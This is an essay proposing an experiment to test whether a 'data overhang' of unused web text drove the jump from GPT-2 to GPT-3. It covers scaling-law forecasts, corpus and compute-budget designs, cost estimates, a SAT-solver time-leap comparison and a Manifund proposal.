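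In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blogger guessed that an earlier 600-fold fall in cost might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips, and 8 from better text. Better algorithms and better text reduce the arithmetic, and their factors multiply to 40, which is within the range above. The blogger wrote the post quickly and disclaims any expertise, so the agreement shows only that the guess is possible. In this guess, better text accounts for 56% of the reduction in arithmetic on a logarithmic scale, close to the bottom of the 2026 experiment's range.

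### Whether algorithmic progress is mostly better text

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters tend to credit algorithms with whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls his case the best it knows of for this position. Developers have moved from lightly processed web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at particular tasks, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data.

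Epoch AI also argues that if efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

The newsletter's writer accepts that better data may account for most of the improvement but is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up". Some studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' output still find very fast progress. Changes whose benefits grow with scale, such as the switch to Transformers, could instead explain part of the improvement.

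Some readers took the unexplained gap that Gundlach and colleagues found as support for Millidge. In the discussion thread *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, one of the Gundlach paper's co-authors rejected that inference. The paper measures efficiency by loss, and it doesn't claim that data must fill the gap or explains improvements in what models can do. The person who started the thread then added a correction. The choice of measure matters because text aimed at a test can greatly raise the score on that test while barely lowering the loss on ordinary web pages.

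A second dispute is closer in date to the GPT models. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter compared three model families on HellaSwag, the story-ending test. DeepMind's Gopher family, from 2021, matched two open families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher's paper described no new method that would obviously explain this, so the commenter took it as a sign of many small improvements in the recipe.

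The blogger replied that Gopher's text could explain it equally well. DeepMind's corpus contained 2.1 terabytes of books, while the open families used the Pile, which has about 100 gigabytes of books. Nobody has trained the same training recipe on both corpora, so neither side could settle the question. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 has the same problem.

### GPT-3's text, token for token

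Millidge's argument mostly concerns a later period. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 mainly on ordinary web pages, selected with simple filters, before synthetic and task-specific text became common. If the Pile represents the public text of GPT-3's time, the 12-fold gain also came from later corpora.

OpenAI's filter is further evidence for this, because it was meant to bring a huge stock of scraped text up to about the standard of the text OpenAI already had. Such filtering could improve the scraped text considerably. In the Pile's comparison, the model trained on cleaned Common Crawl had a loss on LAMBADA 0.52 nats lower than the model trained on the raw version. But the filter's aim gives no reason to expect filtered Common Crawl, which made up 60% of GPT-3's training mixture, to be better than WebText token for token.

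The strongest evidence on the other side is that GPT-3 models had a LAMBADA loss about half a nat lower than GPT-2 models of the same size. Models trained on the raw and cleaned samples differ by about as much, so a change of text alone could produce that gap. The gap between the GPT families may owe more to OpenAI's recipe or to training length than to the books in GPT-3's training data. Books make up about an eighth of the Pile, yet the model trained on the Pile had a slightly higher LAMBADA loss than the one trained on cleaned web pages.

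For a model of GPT-2's size, each token of GPT-3's corpus was probably about as useful as a token of WebText on general tests, and more useful on tests drawn from Wikipedia. If so, the corpus's main advantage was that it gave OpenAI about 25 times as many distinct tokens, which only a much larger model could use fully.

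## What a clean test of a data overhang would require

By 2019 far more text was online than OpenAI had used to train its models. If that unused text made the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 possible, the jump came from a data overhang, meaning a stock of usable text that builds up unused and yields fast gains once something allows developers to train on it. No existing experiment could show this, because each used either runs too short to exhaust the old text or models much smaller than GPT-3.

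### Overhangs of hardware and of text

The word "overhang" comes from arguments about computers. *Hardware overhang*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses it to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software, so the first such system could quickly be followed by many more. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, uses the term for a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently. Some people have also used "overhang" to mean that a finished model takes little computing power to run, though a commenter on the AI Impacts blog thinks this use has become less common.

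*Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), by Andy Jones, applied the idea to GPT-3 two months after OpenAI published the model. Jones defined an overhang as having been able to build transformative AI for some time without anyone realising it, and he thought GPT-3 had exposed one. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could easily have paid $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. The essay *Scaling hypothesis*, on the blogger Gwern's site, also argues that GPT-3 was expensive for deep learning but cheap by the standards of science, business or the military.

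Jones discussed text only as a possible obstacle, and he dismissed it. By his reading of OpenAI's scaling work, the amount of text a model needs grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens. He estimated that the world's 130 million books alone hold more words than that. In his account, the unused resource was money for chips.

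A data overhang can look like unspent willingness to buy compute, because both leave text unused. If a lab in 2018 could have trained a much better model at the same cost by switching to a larger corpus, it had a data overhang. If the larger corpus would have helped only in a run costing a hundred times more, the lab was short of compute, and the text was unused because nobody had paid for a model that could use it.

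An earlier version of the data overhang idea appears in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, Bostrom suggested that a smart AI might improve very quickly by reading the whole internet. In the discussion below, one participant asked why such a system wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to becoming smart. Another replied that the ability to use text might jump suddenly, but admitted that the jump would need explaining.

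The same objection applies to GPT-3. If extra text would have improved the models of 2018, researchers had good reason to use it then, so anyone who claims a data overhang has to explain why researchers didn't.

### Three claims to test

The claim that a data overhang drove the early GPT gains combines three others:

- Before 2019, the stock of usable text was much larger than the text that models were trained on.
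- Extra text would have improved models at the compute budgets of the time.
- Once labs tapped the text, it produced a fast gain.

Testing the claim about the stock of text requires no training runs. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024 (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). It also estimates that the stock grows by 0–10% a year and that developers can train on 10–40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance much.

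At the least favourable end of each range, the indexed web of 2019 held about 80 trillion tokens. About 8 trillion of those were usable, roughly 850 times the size of WebText. More directly, OpenAI prepared 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3, 43 times the size of WebText, with a filter that didn't depend on a large language model. The first claim is therefore very likely true.

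The claim about a fast gain is harder to make precise because "fast" needs a standard of comparison. Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of large language models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the text would have tripled in the year and a quarter between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but OpenAI increased the number of distinct tokens about 25-fold. OpenAI also spent far more on compute during the same months, so the dates aren't enough to determine which increase produced the gain.

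Only the claim about old compute budgets needs a new experiment, which would also show how large a gain the text could have given.

### Corpora and compute budgets

The experiment would train models on five corpora at several compute budgets, with the same training recipe throughout. Comparing the corpora would separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of the kind of text and the tools used to prepare it.

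| Corpus | Distinct tokens | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Books similar to GPT-1's | 1.2 billion | Starting point for 2018 |
| OpenWebText | 9 billion | Starting point for 2019 |
| GPT-3-style mixture, cut down | 9 billion | Effect of the kind of text, against OpenWebText |
| GPT-3-style mixture, in full | 500 billion | Effect of the amount, against the cut-down mixture |
| The same sources, prepared with current tools | 500 billion | Effect of better software |

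The mixtures should include only text that existed before 2019. Common Crawl's archives go back far enough, and they also let a researcher reprocess old pages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did this with a crawl from 2019. It compared Common Crawl's extracted text with text it extracted itself from the original pages, and concluded that Common Crawl's version was not the best for training. Today's tools can therefore make a better corpus from the pages of 2019 than OpenAI could have made at the time, which is why the last row needs to be separate.

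The compute budgets should match those used to train GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were about 8.3 × 10¹⁹, 1.7 × 10²¹ and 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The GPT-2 figure is 20 petaflop/s-days, from the middle of the plausible range. A fourth budget of 2.3 × 10²² operations would fall between the last two, which are far apart.

For each combination of corpus and budget, the researchers should tune model size, learning rate, dropout and weight decay. The last two matter because results on repeated text depend heavily on them. Using OpenAI's original model sizes would bias the comparison, because a 175-billion-parameter model is far too large for 9 billion tokens.

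The test should allow many passes over a corpus and stop training when the loss on held-out text stops falling. Without early stopping, an old corpus would look worse at a large compute budget than at a small one, even though a lab with the large budget could have stopped training sooner.

### Scoring the models

A common test set is harder to build than the training corpora, because any test text favours models trained on similar text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), which crossed seven recipes with seven corpora, used benchmark questions instead. Those scores are noisier, and a small model may score barely above chance.

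The main score could be the average loss on held-out web pages, books, news and Wikipedia, with each source's weight in the average fixed before any training. Publishing the loss on each source would show whether a model did well only on text like its training corpus. LAMBADA and a few question-answering tests would show whether a lower loss led to better task performance.

The date of the test text matters too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three large web corpora, each built with a different filter and covering crawls from 2013 onwards. In all three, vocabulary, sentence structure and topics changed over the years. Test pages from 2025 would favour the corpus with the newest text, so the held-out pages should also date from before 2019.

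Before training, the researchers should remove from all five corpora any text that overlaps with the test set, which OpenAI failed to do fully for GPT-3. They also need one held-out set for choosing the model size and stopping point and a separate one for the final score. If the same set were used for both, the final score would partly reflect luck in that choice.

### The quantity to estimate

For each budget, the experiment should estimate the compute-equivalent gain from the new text. This gain is usually defined as how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one. That definition doesn't work here, because a model limited to 9 billion tokens may never match one with plenty of text, however long it trains.

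Reversing the comparison solves the problem. Let L_old(C) be the lowest loss that any model reaches on the old text with a budget of at most C operations. Let C\* be the smallest budget at which a model on the new text does equally well. The gain is then:

G(C) = C / C\*

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares in the same direction, finding the smallest budget at which a model trained on the newer corpus matches the score of one trained on the older corpus. A G of 1 means that the new text doesn't help. A G of 10 means that a lab with the new text could have matched its old model with a tenth of the budget.

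The gain also provides a standard for what counts as "fast". Gundlach and colleagues report that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a G of 4 equals about a year of compute growth and a G of 10 about 20 months.

### A forecast from the existing formulas

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text gives a rough idea of what to expect. They combined it with a Chinchilla-type law, fitted to the C4 web corpus:

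L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1488/D^0.353

Here N is the number of parameters after the discount for surplus parameters, and D is the number of tokens after the discount for repeated text. The table compares WebText, at 9.5 billion tokens, with unlimited text of the same kind, using the best model size for each.

| Budget | Tokens read with unlimited text | Loss on WebText | Loss with unlimited text | G |
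|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1's | 16 billion | 2.61 | 2.61 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2's | 75 billion | 2.35 | 2.30 | 1.9 |
| Between GPT-2's and GPT-3's | 270 billion | 2.28 | 2.14 | about 10 |
| GPT-3's | 1 trillion | 2.27 | 2.04 | about 120 |

At GPT-2's compute budget, unlimited text would help less than doubling compute. It would help as much as multiplying compute by about 120 at GPT-3's budget, mainly because extra compute barely helps models trained on WebText at that scale. If the formula is right, a lab in 2019 had little reason to want more text until it was ready to pay for a much larger training run.

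From a baseline of GPT-2's compute and WebText, adding only text lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, adding only compute lowers it by 0.08, and adding both lowers it by 0.31. The joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 looks more like a data overhang. With GPT-1's compute and 1.2 billion tokens, the size of its corpus, the formula gives a loss of 2.78. Switching to WebText without adding compute lowers the loss by 0.16 nats, while raising compute to GPT-2's level without changing the text lowers it by only 0.07. Switching to WebText would have helped GPT-1 about as much as tripling its compute, which is roughly ten months of growth in compute budgets.

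The forecast could be too low at small budgets because it treats all text as equally good. A run with GPT-1's budget trains on about 16 billion tokens, so with 500 billion available, researchers could train it on just the best 3%. The experiment should include runs on selected text, since a large stock may help a small model mostly by letting researchers choose better text.

The forecast is less reliable at GPT-3's budget, because the formula ignores the harm that too many passes over the data can do. If Chai and Xiong are right about that harm, WebText would do worse than the table shows and G would be larger. Better regularisation would reduce G.

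### Reading the results

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| New text gives a large G at the budgets of GPT-1 and GPT-2 | A data overhang: labs could have had better models for the same compute |
| Extra compute gives most of the joint gain even on old text | Compute drove the jump |
| Neither change helps much alone, but both together help a lot | New text was a prerequisite, and the gain has no single split |
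| Either change alone gives most of the joint gain | Text and compute could replace each other, and again there is no single split |
| Only text prepared with current tools helps at old budgets | The gain depended on software that didn't exist in 2019 |

To give a clear result, the test would need a threshold set in advance. It would be reasonable to count G as large if it exceeds 4, the factor by which compute grows in a year. By that standard, the forecast of about 3 for GPT-1 would fall just short of a data overhang, and the 1.9 for GPT-2 well short.

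If the cut-down GPT-3 mixture beat OpenWebText, the kind of text would be responsible, since both have the same number of tokens. The result would therefore not show whether there was a shortage of text. It could still count as an overhang, because the better text was also available but unused, but a lab would have needed to choose its text better rather than collect more.

Random variation between runs limits how small a gain the experiment can detect. Kaplan and colleagues put this variation at about 0.05 nats in their tests of learning-rate schedules, and an error of that size in one loss changes G by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Three seeds per combination would cut the error nearly in half. That should be enough to tell a gain of 4 from no gain, but not to detect a gain of 2.

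### What it would cost

At the recent compute price in Karpathy's nanochat, about $48 for 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, a GPT-3-sized run would cost about $380,000, a thirteenth of the $5 million that Jones quoted in 2020. The run would take about 127,000 GPU-hours, or five days on 1,000 GPUs.

The true cost would be higher because nanochat runs on a single machine with eight processors, and a run spread over a thousand loses more time to communication between them. A GPT-3-sized run is still modest by current standards. It would take about seven times as much compute as each run Nvidia used to compare corpora, which took about 4.8 × 10²² operations.

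Searching for good settings multiplies the compute needed. Suppose the researchers try five model sizes and three learning rates for every corpus at the two smallest budgets, then repeat the best run with two more seeds. At the two largest budgets, they try three sizes with a learning rate extrapolated from the smaller runs, and repeat the best run once.

| Budget | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
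| GPT-1's | 85 | $100 | $8,500 |
| GPT-2's | 85 | $2,100 | $180,000 |
| Between GPT-2's and GPT-3's | 20 | $28,000 | $550,000 |
| GPT-3's | 20 | $380,000 | $7.6 million |

Early stopping would reduce the last figure, since runs on the three small corpora would probably end long before using the full budget. If those runs cost almost nothing, the top row of compute would cost about $3 million.

A group without that much money could leave out GPT-3's budget and spend about $740,000. The forecast for G is about 10 at the largest remaining budget and 1.9 at GPT-2's, so the smaller experiment should still show whether the value of extra text grows with compute. It would also fully answer the question about old budgets, which concerns only the cheap runs.

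### Time-leap tests in other fields

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a similar experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* to compare the effects of better hardware and better algorithms. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The researchers ran solvers from 1996–2003 and 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, with 200 problems and 15 minutes for each. The table shows the average share of problems solved by the three solvers in each group.

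| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new computer alone added 13.7 points and the new solvers alone added 20.5, but together they added 69.2. Hardware therefore accounts for 20% of the gain if it is added first and 70% if it is added last, close to the 17% and 72% that the Kaplan formula gives for text. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That holds for the average solver, but if each team counts every problem that at least one of its solvers could handle, old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old one tie at 124.

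The solver that won a 2019 competition solved only 77 problems on the old computer, far fewer than the other two new solvers, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. A training recipe tuned on plentiful text could do badly on a small corpus for the same reason, so it is worth tuning each combination separately despite the extra computation.

They also had to reject one set of problems because it was too easy for modern solvers and another because some of its problems were too large for the old computer. In a language-model test, a benchmark can similarly be too hard for every model at GPT-1's budget or too easy for every model at GPT-3's, while loss has neither problem.

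The source code of one old solver seemed to be lost, and another wouldn't run on any recent operating system. Anyone recreating GPT-2's training would face a similar problem, because OpenAI never released the full training dataset, WebText.

### The proposal on Manifund

A proposal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for research, describes a "data time-leap" for language models. The project would train old and new algorithms on old and new text, then use Shapley values to divide the compute savings between algorithms and text. It would also keep the training recipe fixed and change the text, at several scales, and repeat this with one dataset for each year from 2014 to 2026. The aim is to learn whether better text explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. If it does, rules meant to slow AI development would need to cover data as well as algorithms.

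The yearly datasets would improve on existing tests, because they could show whether the value of text rose steadily or jumped in a particular year. But the central comparison crosses text with algorithms, so it can't show whether existing text was underused for lack of compute. Testing that would require the plan's several scales to include compute budgets large enough to exhaust the old corpora. The forecast puts that point above GPT-2's budget for a corpus the size of WebText.

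The Shapley split would also hide the most informative numbers. In the SAT experiment, it would credit 45% of the gain to hardware and 55% to algorithms, without showing that the two changes together produced twice the sum of their separate gains. Publishing all four scores requires no extra experiments.

### What would remain unsettled

The experiment could show what a lab in 2019 could have achieved, but not the model size and amount of text it would have chosen. With unlimited text and GPT-3's budget, the formula's best model has about 52 billion parameters and is trained on a trillion tokens. OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, in line with the scaling advice of the time. Tuning every combination with today's knowledge makes the old text, and probably the new text, look better than it would have in practice. Adding a few runs with OpenAI's original choices would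 show how much of the result depends on hindsight.

Willingness to spend is even harder to test. Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger within months, and none appeared in the following year, although he had shown that several companies could afford them. A large G at GPT-1's budget would raise the same question about text, because it would mean that labs had passed up a cheap improvement. Training runs can't show whether the labs didn't know about it or doubted that a lower loss was worth the effort of collecting a new corpus.

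Collecting old text later causes a different problem, because web pages disappear. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that 2–16% of links stop working each year. At those rates, 13–70% of the pages from 2019 could no longer be downloaded today. The surviving pages are probably better maintained than average, so a corpus rebuilt from live links would make the old web look better than it was. Common Crawl's stored copies avoid this, but only for the pages it saved.

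Later knowledge can enter the test through the choice of pages, even if the pages themselves are old. People who built a classifier in 2025 to recognise useful pages had seen which text improved many earlier models. Running it on a 2018 crawl produces a corpus that nobody in 2018 could have selected. Using only the filters of the time avoids this problem but may underestimate what a determined lab could have done, since OpenAI's filter was a first attempt and a few more months of work might have improved it.
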